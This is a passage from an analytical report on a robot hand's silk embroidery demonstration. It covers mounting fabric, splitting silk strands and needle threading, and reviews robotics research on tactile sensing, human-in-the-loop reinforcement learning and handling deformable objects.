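Zhu and colleagues also compress the 20 joint commands for each hand into 9 numbers that describe coordinated finger movements, so when the robot experiments, its fingers move together in roughly human ways instead of jerking one joint at a time. The experiments take place on the real robot because simulators reproduce contact poorly. Silk would be harder to simulate than a marker pen.

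HIL-SERL, a system from 2024, combined reinforcement learning on a real robot with takeovers by a human operator, and researchers still compare newer methods with it. Yin and colleagues object that it and similar systems use each takeover once and waste the rest of the information in it. They train an additional model to predict how likely the operator is to take over at the next step, and they penalise the policy for heading into situations where a takeover is likely. Operators usually step in before an object falls, so the policy gets this warning earlier than it would from a failed attempt.

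### Results from published experiments

Yin and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm whose hand has 16 independent joints. They recorded 15 to 30 demonstrations for each of five tasks. After training, they switched off the pedal, so the operator could not help the robot but could still stop it in an emergency.

| Task | Successes with imitation alone | Successes with the full method |
|---|---|---|
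| Pick up a cube | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up an irregular Lego object | 19 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick up an object and place it | 13 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull open a drawer | 11 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open a drawer, put an object in and close it | 7 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Imitation alone did worst on the longest task, as expected if errors accumulate. However, the human corrections helped less than they appear to in the table. Reinforcement learning without any corrections picked up the cube in 25 of 30 trials. Adding corrections in the usual way changed the result by at most one trial on any task, and results improved further only with the model that predicts takeovers. There was one operator and one training run for each task and method, so luck may account for some of the differences.

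Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work for the maker of the Wuji Hand, used a robot closer to Agilink's hardware, with two hands that each have 20 active degrees of freedom. They recorded 200 demonstrations for each of five tasks with marker pens, which included passing a pen from one hand to the other, turning it within the fingers, and writing. They added corrections and reinforcement learning only where failures remained, and the robot then succeeded in all 20 trials of every task. Twenty trials leave some doubt, because a policy that succeeds 86 per cent of the time would still pass all 20 about 5 per cent of the time. Each task takes at most about 30 seconds, and the study did not cover longer sequences.

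Training on the robot itself can take about an hour. With *HiFun* (2026), a method for dexterous hands, the need for human help fell towards zero within an hour on each of six tasks. A version of HIL-SERL still needed frequent help by then. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that training a robot arm averaged 63 minutes across five simpler tasks, with 82.5 per cent success. People controlled the robot for about a third of its training steps.

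Few of these tasks involve anything as soft as silk. The closest is pulling out a paper tissue, which requires a precise pinch. A robot hand trained with *DexHiL* (2026) succeeded in 19 of 20 trials after three rounds of corrections, compared with 15 of 20 for a version trained offline. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance.

Agilink has also used reinforcement learning on a real robot in a factory trial, in which one of its hands uses a power screwdriver to fasten another hand for testing. 蒋 reports a 98 per cent success rate for the full 72-step job. The company therefore has the skills and equipment to train a hand for embroidery in this way. A few days of work per step seems a reasonable guess, but it could easily be wrong because the trial did not involve silk.

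*HiFun* also explains why success during training can be misleading. When a person steps in and finishes the task, the attempt counts as a success even though the policy could not have finished alone. *HiFun*'s designers therefore track how often people have to help. The same figure for the embroidery would show how much of the work the hand could do by itself and would be more informative than the film.

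### Brooks's argument about touch

Some roboticists doubt that robot hands can learn delicate work from the data most companies collect. The best-known version of this argument is Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks led a humanoid robot group at MIT and later founded the robot maker Rethink Robotics. His essay is aimed mainly at the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla, which had said they would train robots on video of people doing everyday tasks.

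Brooks starts with the successes of machine learning in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. All three learn from huge amounts of data, but engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering. Image networks have a structure modelled on the visual system of animals, and language models receive text already divided into short pieces. People had spent decades learning to record and transmit sound and pictures before any of this worked, and they have no comparable technology for touch.

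Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The skin of the palm and fingers has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Video records how fingers move but not the forces and sensations that guide them, so Brooks concludes that video alone can't be enough to teach dexterity.

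Teleoperation only partly solves the problem, because the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who estimated from videos that robots trained this way were precise to about 1 to 3 cm. That is roughly a hundred times the width of an embroidery needle's eye.

Brooks also thinks that robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. A policy only reacts to the current sensor readings, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks discloses in the essay that he has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has to explain to investors why they aren't humanoid.

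The argument is convincing for silk but weaker as a general rule. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match, so vision and the remaining sensations can partly replace fingertip touch. The policy that Zhu and colleagues trained can write with a pen using camera images, an instruction and joint positions, but no touch readings. But a pen stays in view, while a split strand pinched between two fingertips can shift without the fingers visibly moving.

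### Agilink's glove and what it leaves unproved

One reply to Brooks is that companies have begun to collect touch data. Brooks welcomes an MIT experiment in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what it touches, while the wearer feels some of the forces at its joints. Agilink presented its own glove, the OmniGlove Pro, on 29 October 2026. According to 蒋, it has 746 touch-sensing points and uses a magnetic field and motion sensors to track each fingertip to a stated precision of 0.1 mm.

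Agilink's chief scientist, Huang Bidan, largely agrees with Brooks about the problem. She compares today's AI models to a brain in a vat that has seen endless pictures but never touched anything. The company thinks teleoperation gives good data but is expensive and needs specialist operators. It considers video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint cheap but useful only for the early, general stage of training, because the video tracks the fingers too imprecisely and doesn't record touch. Agilink's chief executive, Qiao Tianjie, expects gloves to supply large amounts of data because people can wear them during ordinary activities.

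Huang judges a recording by whether it is "real-robot ready", meaning that a robot can achieve the same result as the person after Agilink has processed the data and mapped it onto the robot. For example, if someone moves a coffee from A to B, the robot must be able to do the same in the same scene, with the coffee starting in the same position. This test is stricter than checking whether the recorded movements look right, because it also exposes errors in the glove and the mapping.

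The reports don't connect the glove with the embroidery, and the glove's specifications suggest that it would record silk work poorly. Its touch points have a spatial resolution of 3 mm, about 75 times coarser than the robot's fingertips. The glove could register that a finger is pressing on something, but it couldn't locate a strand less than 0.1 mm wide. If it covers the fingertips, it would also dull the wearer's sense of touch, which an embroiderer relies on. The glove tracks the fingers to 0.1 mm, but the robot hand's repeatability of 0.2 mm limits the benefit of that precision.

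The robot's fingertips could supply better touch data during teleoperation. Agilink says they can distinguish forces of about 0.005 newtons, which is easily enough to separate a 0.17-newton grip on a thread from a 0.25-newton one. But the operator may not feel those forces, in which case the data would record the touch without a person's reaction to it.

Better touch data doesn't guarantee a more dexterous robot. The British research agency ARIA (2026) published an interview about fitting touch sensors to another robot hand. The interviewee says the sensors won't instantly produce human-level manipulation, because the sensor, hand, software and control system all have to work together. To show that the glove's touch readings help, Agilink would need to train otherwise identical policies with and without them and compare the policies' success rates. 蒋 reports no such comparison.

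The glove also doesn't address Brooks's point about plans. Agilink's factory trial comes closer to addressing it. 蒋 reports that a separate program in the trial, called Omni-Maestro, checks each step and goes back to an earlier one after a failure. It is unknown whether the embroidery robot used anything similar.

The replay test also suits a coffee cup much better than a thread. A tester can return a cup to its exact starting position, but a loose strand of silk lies differently each time, so a robot that only repeated a recorded movement would usually miss it. A more useful test for silk would be to lay out many threads in different positions and count how often the trained policy picks them up without help.

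## Mounting the fabric and splitting the silk

Agilink's hand began by mounting the fabric on a frame, as an embroiderer does. 智东西 divides the mounting into four actions, each using its own part of the hand, but doesn't describe the frame. *Dressing a Slate Frame for Embroidery* (Corbet, 2008) explains a Western equivalent, the slate frame, which dates back at least to the Middle Ages. It has a roller at the top, another at the bottom, and two side bars called stretchers. Winding the fabric onto the rollers tightens it in one direction, and lacing its free edges to the stretchers tightens it in the other. Three of the four actions fit a frame like this. Agilink's press release mentions an embroidery hoop instead, but that is probably a loose translation, because a hoop grips cloth between two rings and needs neither rollers nor cord.

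智东西 doesn't say how the actions can fail. The likely faults follow from the mechanics of a frame.

In the first action, 嵌绳 ("setting in the cord"), the fingertips pinch a thin cord and put it in place. The cord presumably wedges the edge of the silk into a groove in the roller. If the grip is too light, the cord slides back as the fingers push. If it is too tight, the cord may stick to the soft fingertips and come out when they let go. A cord that goes in at a slant leaves one side of the silk longer than the other. With 3 mm of extra silk on a 300 mm length, the tight side has to stretch by 1 per cent before the loose side carries any load.

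Next, the whole palm presses the silk flat for the roller. *A Versatile Underactuated Robotic Hand for Cloth Manipulation* explains that a point contact can pick out an edge or a single wrinkle but controls very little cloth, while a line or a flat surface controls more of it and presses evenly. It also warns that a broad contact can trap nearby wrinkles. The roller's next turn would then bury the trapped wrinkle under another layer of silk. The palm's touch-sensing points are several millimetres apart, so a narrow crease could lie between them undetected.

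In the third action, the web of the thumb, the curved edge between thumb and forefinger, spreads a fan-shaped face. The contact is closer to a line. According to the same paper, cloth sags into a parabola when it hangs from too small a contact, whereas a wider one stretches it evenly. Too much force could distort the weave, and an off-centre push would leave one side tighter than the other. A circle stitched on unevenly stretched silk turns into an oval when the silk comes off the frame. The robot may have limited touch feedback here, because the published descriptions put touch sensors on the fingertips, finger pads and palm but don't mention the web. It is unclear why a fan appears in the middle of this sequence. The film may switch to a mount for a fan, or the outlet may have misheard the name of a frame part.

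Last, the finger pads hold a cord and pass it through a row of small holes. The hand has to aim the end of the cord, push it in, let go and take hold again on the other side. A small error in position makes the cord miss the hole, and a loose grip lets it slip back. A less obvious problem is tension, because the formula for friction in a tendon-driven hand applies to any cord that bends around something. If the cord makes half a turn at each hole and the coefficient of friction is 0.3, only 39 per cent of a pull at the end gets past the first hole, 15 per cent past the second and 6 per cent past the third. Pulling hard at the end therefore can't take up slack further back, so the hand has to tighten each section as it goes, without pulling the frame out of shape.

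智东西 doesn't say how much of the mounting the hand did alone, or whether a person steadied the frame.

### From one strand to sixteen

*Tutorial on Splitting Mulberry Silk Threads for Embroidery*, from the craft seller Sinocultural, describes how to split silk. The embroiderer runs her fingers along the thread a few times to loosen it, then holds its middle between her right thumb and index finger. She parts the filaments over her index finger with her left thumb. She then slides her left thumb and index finger down the gap until the two halves separate at the end, and repeats this for the rest of the length.

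According to the tutorial, a thread has 16 filaments, each of which divides into 8 finer ones, making 128 in total. Sixteen would therefore be a natural place to stop, because the last round of splitting only separates strands that already exist. This repeated halving is standard. *Embroidery Techniques from Around the World*, a guide from the Embroiderers' Guild of America, lists halves, quarters, eighths, sixteenths "or even finer". It doesn't suit every thread, though. Needle 'n Thread, Mary Corbet's embroidery site, mentions a 12-ply silk sold in the United States, which halves evenly to 6 and then 3 plies but no further.

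One of the robot's fingers separates the strand while the others hold the thread taut, according to Antipov and Российская газета. A simple two-jaw gripper can't do this because it needs both jaws to hold the thread.

智东西 stresses that as the strands get finer, the tension and position of each one affect its neighbours, and the state left by one split determines how to make the next. For example, if the finger first divides 16 filaments into 9 and 7 instead of 8 and 8, neither group can divide equally. Even if every later split is as even as possible, four rounds in total produce 15 strands, one of them double, and the double strand will show in fine shading.

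A strand's strength should be roughly proportional to its cross-section, so each split in half should also halve the force it can take. If the whole thread broke at 16 newtons, a sixteenth would break at about 1. A tension that was safe in the first round could snap a strand in the last. Strands also need enough tension, because slack ones curl and cling to each other.

Clinging also becomes a bigger problem relative to strength as the silk is split more finely. Filaments stick to their neighbours along their surfaces, and a strand's surface shrinks only in proportion to its diameter. A sixteenth strand is about a quarter as wide as the original thread, so it has a quarter of the surface but only a sixteenth of the strength. The same kind of snag therefore takes up about four times as large a share of the strand's strength.

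Embroidery silk often snags. Needle 'n Thread explains that Chinese embroidery silk comes straight off the cocoon as a continuous filament, which makes it shine but lets it catch on anything slightly rough, including chapped skin. A robot's silicone fingertip doesn't chap, but it can wear, and a filament could easily catch in the seam where the soft skin meets the hard casing. Corbet often finds flaws in cheaper skeins and sometimes has to cut the thread early or skip a length. A robot would need to recognise such a flaw before pulling on the thread, or it would mistake the flaw for a splitting error.

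### How much of the splitting the hand did

The hand completed only the first two or three operations (前两三次操作) on its own, and Fu's demonstration and joint work covered the rest. 智东西 doesn't define an operation, which could be one split or one round in which every strand is split. Each split adds one strand, so turning one thread into 16 takes 15 splits, in rounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8. An embroiderer who needs only one strand that fine can get it in four splits by splitting just one of the two halves each time.

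| Meaning of "operation" | Splits the hand made alone | Finest strand it made alone |
|---|---|---|
| One split, when all the silk is to be divided | 2 or 3 of 15 | A quarter of the thread |
| One split, when only one piece is halved each time | 2 or 3 of 4 | A quarter or an eighth |
| One full round of splits | 3 or 7 of 15 | A quarter or an eighth |

The hand's share of the splits ranges from 13 to 75 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use. But on every reading, the hand stopped at a quarter or an eighth of the thread (last column) and didn't make a sixteenth by itself.

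Российская газета leaves out Fu's part in the splitting. Antipov explains the finger technique without saying how far the hand got alone, and Kardoudi writes that the hand "learned to split silk strands". None of this is exactly false, since the lesson did aim at 16 strands and the robot did split silk, but a reader of Российская газета would conclude that the robot had made all 16, which 智东西's account contradicts. 智东西's version is more credible because it is specific where vagueness would have made the robot look better.

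The robot may, for example, have held the thread taut while Fu parted it, or Fu may have started each gap and let the robot finish it. Holding the thread helps, but it is probably the easier half of the job, because the separating finger has to find a gap between filaments it can barely feel.

The fingertip sensor may have limited how finely the hand could split the silk. If the thread was 0.3 mm wide, a quarter would be about 0.15 mm wide and an eighth about 0.11 mm, thick enough for the sensor to detect, while a sixteenth, at 0.075 mm, would be borderline. Nobody has published the width of Fu's thread, so this may be a coincidence. Strength or a lack of training data could equally explain why the hand stopped where it did.

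### Why thread and cloth are hard to model

McKenna and Oyekan (2026), in *A Perspective on Open Challenges in Deformable Object Manipulation*, review research on robots that handle soft things. They describe perception as a search for the shape that best explains what the sensors recorded:

X* = arg min ‖O − R(X)‖

Here X is a possible shape of the object, R(X) is what the sensors would record if the object had that shape, and O is what they actually recorded. The software tries different shapes and keeps the one with the smallest mismatch.

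X contains six numbers for a rigid needle. Software usually represents a thread as a chain of points. A 200 mm strand with a point every 2 mm has about 100 points with three coordinates each, so X needs about 300 numbers for one strand and 4,800 for 16. The software also has to work out which of the 120 pairs of strands are touching.

The search can fail even with a fast computer because the fingers hide the most important part of the thread, so several shapes may fit the camera image equally well. McKenna and Oyekan note that researchers often fill such gaps with a physics simulation, but this requires an accurate model of the material. For silk, the model would need values for friction, stiffness and cling, which change with every split. Touch supplies detail at the point of contact, where the camera's view is blocked, though according to the review, robots rarely rely on touch alone.

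The review also identifies the problem of defining when a task is finished. People disagree, for example, about when a cloth counts as folded. A silk split should presumably leave two unbroken strands of nearly equal thickness along the whole length. But reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and measuring the thickness of two loose strands may be nearly as hard as splitting them.

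### Experiments with cables, laces and cloth

In *Physics-Informed Tactile-based Shape Estimation of Deformable Linear Objects*, Atari, Ashur and Sintov (2026) tested how much a robot can tell about a cable's shape just by holding its ends. The experiment, at Tel Aviv University, used a braided steel wire 1.5 mm thick and 550 mm long. Two grippers held the ends, one fixed and one on a robot arm, with a camera-based touch sensor on each of the four gripper fingers. The arm bent and twisted the wire while an external camera system tracked 14 markers along it to record its true shape. The researchers trained a neural network on 196,678 of these recordings, then tested how well it could estimate the wire's shape using only touch data and the moving gripper's position.

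A simpler network that used only the gripper's position was wrong by 55 mm on average, because the wire can take many shapes while its ends stay in the same place. Adding the direction in which the wire left the fingers reduced the error only to 51 mm. With the full touch images, the error was 30.5 mm. Touch clearly carries information about parts of the wire that the fingers aren't touching, but 30 mm is still more than 5 per cent of the wire's length. When the researchers changed the length between the grippers to 500 or 580 mm, the error rose to 36 and 40 mm, and the network needed further training for different cables.

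Silk should be much harder to handle by touch than steel wire. A stiff wire pushes and twists against the fingers when it bends, so the forces at its ends give some information about the shape of its middle. A limp silk strand transmits a pull but almost no push or twist, so two fingers holding it might not detect a slack loop between them.

The fingers hold the silk tight during a split, and this tension also makes its shape much easier to predict. A taut strand runs almost straight from one grip to the next, so the software can treat it as a line between two known points.

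*ViTac-Tracing* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simplification. The robot holds one end of an object with one gripper and slides the other gripper along it to the far end, much as an embroiderer slides her fingers down a parted thread. An operator recorded 25 demonstrations with each of four objects: a shoelace, a cable, a towel and a cleaning cloth. The policy learned from a camera above the table and a touch sensor in the sliding gripper. During training, the researchers gave more weight to moments when the object was near the middle of the fingertip, since objects near the rim tend to slip out.

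They ran 40 trials of each version, 10 per object.

| Version | Successes | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 32 of 40 | 1 |
| Without touch | 24 of 40 | 8 |
| Without the camera | 26 of 40 | 0 |
| Without the extra weight on centred contact | 26 of 40 | 9 |

Without touch, the robot dropped things more often, and without the camera it tended to run off the end. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the uncertainty ranges for 32 and 24 successes overlap and the paper's breakdown by object adds up to three drops for the full method instead of one. On a rope and a napkin that it had never handled, the robot succeeded in 26 of 40 trials. Even the shoelace is far thicker and stronger than split silk, and dropping it usually does no damage, so the robot can try again.

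To split a thread, the fingers have to separate its strands as well as follow it. In *Learning Controlled Separation of Small Objects Between Two Fingers*, Kasolowsky and Baeuml (2026) trained a robot hand on a similar task: holding several small pellets between two fingers and letting some fall until the desired number remains, guided by a touch-sensitive skin on one fingertip. The hand learned by trial and error in simulation, and the policy then worked on the real hand. But the pellets are 6 mm across, 80 times the width of a 0.075 mm strand, and they keep their shape, which makes them much easier to simulate than silk.

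## Threading the needle

Once the silk is split, the robot has to pass a strand through the eye of the needle, which 智东西 reports is no more than 0.15 mm. The outlet describes three actions: lining the thread up with the eye, feeding it in and pulling it through, while the tension between hand, needle and thread keeps changing. The robot also has to hold the needle and find the end of the thread before it starts, and catch the thread on the far side before it can pull. The outlet doesn't say whether the robot used one hand or two.

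### The steps and how they fail

A needle pinched between two fingertips can slide, tilt or roll. Only touch can measure how hard the fingers are pressing, and it should also detect sliding and tilting, because the dent in the soft skin moves or turns. Rolling is harder to feel because a round shaft leaves the same dent whichever way the eye faces, but a camera can see it because the eye looks widest face-on. Rolling matters because the eye is a short tunnel through the steel. If the tunnel is 0.15 mm wide and the steel around it is 0.4 mm thick, a 10-degree roll narrows the straight passage to about 0.08 mm. A 21-degree roll closes the passage, so the thread hits steel however well the robot aims.

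The free end of the thread is hard to find. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Precise Robotic Needle-Threading with Tactile Perception and Reinforcement Learning* that a camera easily detects the plug at the end of a network cable, while the end of a thread looks just like the rest of it. Touch gives a clearer signal, because fingers sliding along the thread can feel where it stops. The thread drops if they slide too far, and a long tail hangs from the grip if they stop too early.

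A long tail of thread beyond the fingers is harder to align. If the thread leaves the fingers 1 degree off course, the tip of a 5 mm tail is 0.09 mm off target, compared with 0.035 mm for a 2 mm tail. Gravity and draughts also bend a long tail more. The fingertip sensors may detect the thread's direction as it leaves the grip, but locating the tip relative to the needle's eye requires a camera. With only one camera, a thread that passes in front of or behind the needle can easily be mistaken for one that has gone through.

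Then the robot has to push something that is very bad at being pushed. A thread held at one end buckles when the force on its tip reaches about

F = π²EI / (4L²)

Here E is the stiffness of the material, L is the length of the tail, and I depends on the fourth power of the thread's thickness. A 0.05 mm strand with a 5 mm tail would buckle at about 0.0003 newtons if it were one solid fibre with a stiffness of 10 gigapascals, a reasonable value for silk. Loose filaments bend separately, so a real strand would buckle at a lower force. Agilink says its fingertips can distinguish forces of about 0.005 newtons, so the tip would fold before the fingers detected contact with the needle. The failure would show only on camera, as a bent tip. Halving the length of the tail quadruples the force it can take. Trimming and moistening the end, as people often do, also helps because the filaments stick together.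 Otherwise some can enter the eye while others go round it.

Since the thread buckles so easily, the robot can probably push only a few millimetres through before it has to catch the end. The fingers feeding the thread should keep hold until the catching fingers close, or the thread may slip back out. The catching fingers can miss the thread or knock it out of the eye. They also tend to block the camera's view, so the robot has to confirm the catch by touch. But if the smallest dent the OmniHand's fingertips register is 0.08 mm, they may not feel a 0.05 mm strand.

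The final pull is the best check that the earlier steps worked. If the thread is through the eye, a gentle sideways tug also pulls on the needle, and sensors where the needle is gripped may register the force. If the thread has only passed beside the needle, it comes away freely. Pulling too hard can fray or snap the silk, and pulling too little leaves a short tail that can slip out of the eye at the first stitch.

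### How much error the eye allows

Suppose that the strand is 0.05 mm wide. It fits through a 0.15 mm eye if its centre is within 0.05 mm of the middle, which makes the target 0.1 mm across. The hand's stated repeatability is ±0.2 mm, so the tip can land anywhere in a band 0.4 mm across. If every position in the band is equally likely,

chance of fitting = (eye width − strand width) ÷ (2 × repeatability) = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 25 per cent

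This estimate covers only the width of the eye. Needle eyes are usually long slots, so errors along the needle matter less. The even spread of errors is also a rough assumption. If ±0.2 mm is instead three standard deviations of a bell curve, the tip lands near the middle more often and the chance rises to about 55 per cent.

Thicker strands fit through the eye less often. If the original thread was 0.3 mm wide, a sixteenth of it would fit on 19 per cent of blind attempts and an eighth on 11 per cent. A quarter would fill the eye, although loose silk can squash into a narrower shape.

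The arm that carries the hand adds its own error. If this error is random and also spread over ±0.2 mm, the chance of success falls only slightly, from 25 to 23 per cent. A constant error lowers it more. If the software places the eye 0.25 mm from its true position, every blind attempt misses, because the hand's own scatter is too small to offset the error.

Without a constant error, a robot that kept trying would have a 90 per cent chance of threading the needle within eight attempts, provided that it detected each miss and the thread's tip stayed intact. To succeed on most first attempts, it needs to correct its aim during the movement. A camera measures the gap between tip and eye, the fingers move to close it, and the camera measures again. This can achieve finer alignment than the repeatability figure suggests, because each correction is only a small step from the finger's current position.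 The smallest possible step depends on friction and play in the joints, and the coverage of the hand gives no figure for it. A picture description in Kardoudi's article calls the hand "precise enough to thread a needle", which seems true only if the hand corrects its aim as it moves.

All of this depends on the 0.15 mm figure, and 智东西 doesn't give its source or say which dimension of the eye it describes. Published needle sizes make it plausible. Clover's *"Quick" Desk Needle Threader*, a household gadget, accepts needles from 0.46 to 0.89 mm thick. A 0.15 mm eye would take up about a third of the thinnest needle's width, leaving a similar width of steel on either side. But these are shaft thicknesses, and needle makers can flatten the steel around the eye to fit a wider hole. If the robot's needle had a 0.3 mm eye, the 0.05 mm strand would go through on 63 per cent of blind attempts.

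### Early experiments with gaze and touch

The first robots to thread needles used special equipment. Yu and colleagues describe a 2015 machine that spun the thread so fast that it behaved like a rigid rod, while a high-speed camera tracked it. The machine had only two degrees of freedom and did not mount its own thread. A later system used a laser scanner to follow the thread's tip.

In 2021, Heecheol Kim and colleagues in Tokyo used an ordinary robot arm with a gripper and two cameras. They based the method on human vision, in which a rough view is enough to bring the hand close but the last part of the movement needs sharp central vision. An operator controlled the robot while wearing a headset that showed the camera images and tracked the operator's gaze. From about 204 minutes of recordings, the robot learned where a person would look. It used a small, sharp patch around that point for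 slow, precise movements and a coarse version of the whole image for fast ones.

The operators themselves missed the eye on 36 per cent of tries. The researchers therefore trained a separate network to recognise a miss and another to back the thread away so the robot could try again. They tested each version of the system 16 times, with the needle placed at random in a 9 cm square.

| Version | Picked up the thread | Threaded the needle |
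|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Same network for threading and recovery | 15 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Half the image resolution | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| One camera instead of two | 11 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Coarse image only | 15 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Whole image at full resolution | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In the last row, the network apparently failed to learn which part of the whole image mattered. The image contains everything in the sharp patch, but also a great deal of irrelevant detail. The drops from 13 successes to 8 could be due to chance, but the drops to 2 and 0 are too large for that to be likely.

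Much of the success came from recovering after a miss. The full method recovered from 12 of 13 misses, so only about half of its individual attempts seem to have threaded the needle. A trial could last 50 seconds, and a person judged whether the thread had gone through the eye. The robot didn't have to catch the thread or pull it.

The same cameras would show little detail of Agilink's needle. If an image 1,280 pixels wide covered just the 9 cm square, each pixel would span 0.07 mm and a 0.15 mm eye would be about two pixels wide. A robot working on silk needs a camera much closer to the needle, or one with a narrower view.

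Yu and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, relied mainly on touch. One robot arm held the thread between two camera-based touch sensors. A second arm pressed a third sensor of this kind against the back of the needle's eye, while a base held the needle upright or at an angle. To find the free end, the first arm slid its gripper along the hanging thread until the thread's imprint disappeared from the sensors, which gave the thread's length. It then returned to the start and slid along the thread again, stopping just short of the end. This took one to two minutes.

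A small neural network then estimated the tip's position, allowing for how gravity bent the thread. Its average error was 1.7 to 4.1 mm, depending on the thread, which is much too large to hit a needle's eye. The estimate only had to be accurate enough to bring the tip within reach of the 15 mm square sensor behind the needle. When the tip poked the sensor's soft skin, its camera recorded the outline of the eye and the point of contact. A policy used their positions to move the thread sideways for the next poke, and stopped after five failed pokes.

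The researchers trained this policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with one thread and one needle. At each step, the policy received a penalty proportional to the average distance between the poke and points sampled in the eye. It received a reward of 100 for success and a penalty of 100 for failure. On real robots, the researchers compared it with a simpler method that measured the gap in the image and moved the thread by that distance. They ran 20 trials for each workable pair of thread and needle.

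| Width of the eye | Simpler method | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 mm | 14 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| 1.6 mm | 28 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| 2.4 mm | 43 of 80 | 59 of 80 |
| All | 85 of 180 (47 per cent) | 114 of 180 (63 per cent) |

Both methods did better with wider needle eyes, and even the narrowest eye tested was four times as wide as the one reported for Agilink's needle. The simpler method apparently also used the thread's imprint, so the experiment suggests that learning works better than a fixed rule, but it doesn't show that touch works better than vision.

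A bigger problem for embroidery is that the method doesn't work with soft thread. The tests used nylon, metal and glass fibre threads, which are stiff enough to dent the sensor's skin. Yu and colleagues say that ordinary sewing thread leaves no usable imprint, and a loose silk strand would presumably be worse. A trial also counted as a success once the thread's tip was inside the eye, so this robot didn't have to pull the thread through either.

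### What newer systems add

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Global-Local Interface for On-Demand Teleoperation*, covered the missing steps, but with a person in control. One robot arm put a fishing line through an eye about 3 mm across, then a second arm caught the line and pulled it through. The operator used scaled-down copies of the robot arms for large movements, then pressed a pedal to switch to a device that tracked the fingertips for small ones. The robot could scale down the fingertip movements; at one tenth, a 1 mm tremor in the operator's hand would move the line by 0.1 mm. The researchers filmed the threading but gave no success rate for it. Because the operator watches the line and corrects it, teleoperated threading is weak evidence that a policy could do the same.

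Two members of the 2021 gaze team have since worked on GazeBot, a method by Takizawa, Karino and colleagues that aims to make learned movements reusable in unfamiliar situations. It combines gaze with "bottlenecks" in a movement. In threading, a natural bottleneck would be the moment just before the tip enters the eye, because the last movement is much the same wherever the needle is.

Lacing a shoe is an easier version of the problem. In *TouchGuide* (2026), a robot arm takes a shoelace from a clamp and puts it through the eyelets of a shoe. It doesn't grip the lace in exactly the same place each time, so the policy uses touch to estimate how the lace lies in the gripper and adjusts the direction of the push. Only the lace's tip is stiff enough to go through, and split silk has no stiff tip unless someone makes one, perhaps by moistening or waxing the end.

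With rigid objects, contact with the hole can also help with alignment. *Touch2Insert* (2026) describes a robot that touches the end of a peg and the rim of a hole, works out both shapes and lines them up. It then lowers the peg with the arm set to yield slightly, so that contact with the hole can guide the peg into place. Earlier systems that relied on vision often had to search for the hole in a spiral, which took longer. Neither the yielding arm nor the spiral search suits silk very well, because a thread bends on contact instead of passing the force to the arm and dropping into the hole as a peg does.

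The two-stage approach in *RodForesight* (2026), a method for inserting slender rods, is a better idea to borrow. The first stage brings the rod from widely varying starting positions into a small area near the hole. A second policy then handles the corrections that depend on contact. The 2021 and 2023 experiments also separated the approach from the final alignment, though in different ways. A hand with a repeatability of ±0.2 mm would probably need to do the same.

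Surgical robots usually don't have to thread needles, because suture needles generally come with the thread attached, but they do have to keep track of fine thread. When a robot can't reach a needle directly, the method in *Reeling It In* (2026) has it grasp the loose thread and follow it to the needle. This worked in 65 per cent of trials when needle and thread were partly hidden. *Live Thread Reconstruction for Autonomous Manipulation* (October 2026) continuously updates a 3D model of the thread instead of building it from a single image. In hard cases, the robot picked up the needle in 14 of 15 trials, compared with 7 of 10 using single images. In easier cases, it managed 13 of 15, compared with 18 of 20, so the benefit isn't certain. The model also stayed stable when the grippers hid long stretches of thread, as long as it had started from a clear image. This is more useful for embroidery,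 because fingers also hide the thread when they close around it as it comes out of a needle.

A robot working alone also has to know whether it has succeeded. *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies* (2026) uses a number that is 0 while a cable is outside a loop and 1 once it has passed through. This describes the goal better than the distance from the thread's tip to the needle's eye, which can be tiny even when the thread is on the wrong side of the needle. The cable-threading tests took place only in simulation, with 100 trials for each method. With a real needle, the robot would still need to see the thread clearly enough to tell whether it had passed through the eye.

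### Linkerbot's demonstrations

In early 2026, before Agilink did so, the Chinese start-up Linkerbot showed a robot hand threading a needle at a technology park in south-eastern Beijing. A robot from another company, TARS, has also threaded one. CGTN reported that Linkerbot's hand has up to 42 degrees of freedom and presented the threading as a sign of its flexibility. CGTN didn't say whether the hand worked autonomously, copied an operator or followed a programmed path, and it gave no needle size, thread type or number of attempts.

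FedEx's interview *From Demo To Deployment* (July 2026) lists needle threading among the abilities of Linkerbot's hands, along with playing the piano and tightening a screw in under two seconds. It also doesn't say whether the threading was autonomous. FedEx had given the company a special mention in a grant contest, so the interview is a friendly profile, not an independent test.

The interview gives the precision of Linkerbot's flagship L30 as 0.2 mm. If that means ±0.2 mm repeatability, the L30 would have the same one-in-four chance as Agilink's hand with a 0.15 mm eye and a 0.05 mm strand. It would do much better with a household needle. If the eye is wider than 0.45 mm, the whole error band fits inside it, and a blind attempt should succeed every time, as long as the robot knows where the needle is and the thread stays straight. Needle size therefore matters a great deal when comparing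 the two companies' films.

Linkerbot's co-founder, Su Yang, said in an interview that the company once put too much emphasis on peak performance and visually impressive results, then found that its hands were not always stable in real use. It now puts more weight on continuous operation and on how often a hand completes its task. The interview includes no completion rate for threading a needle.

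## Twisting the thread and stitching with the master

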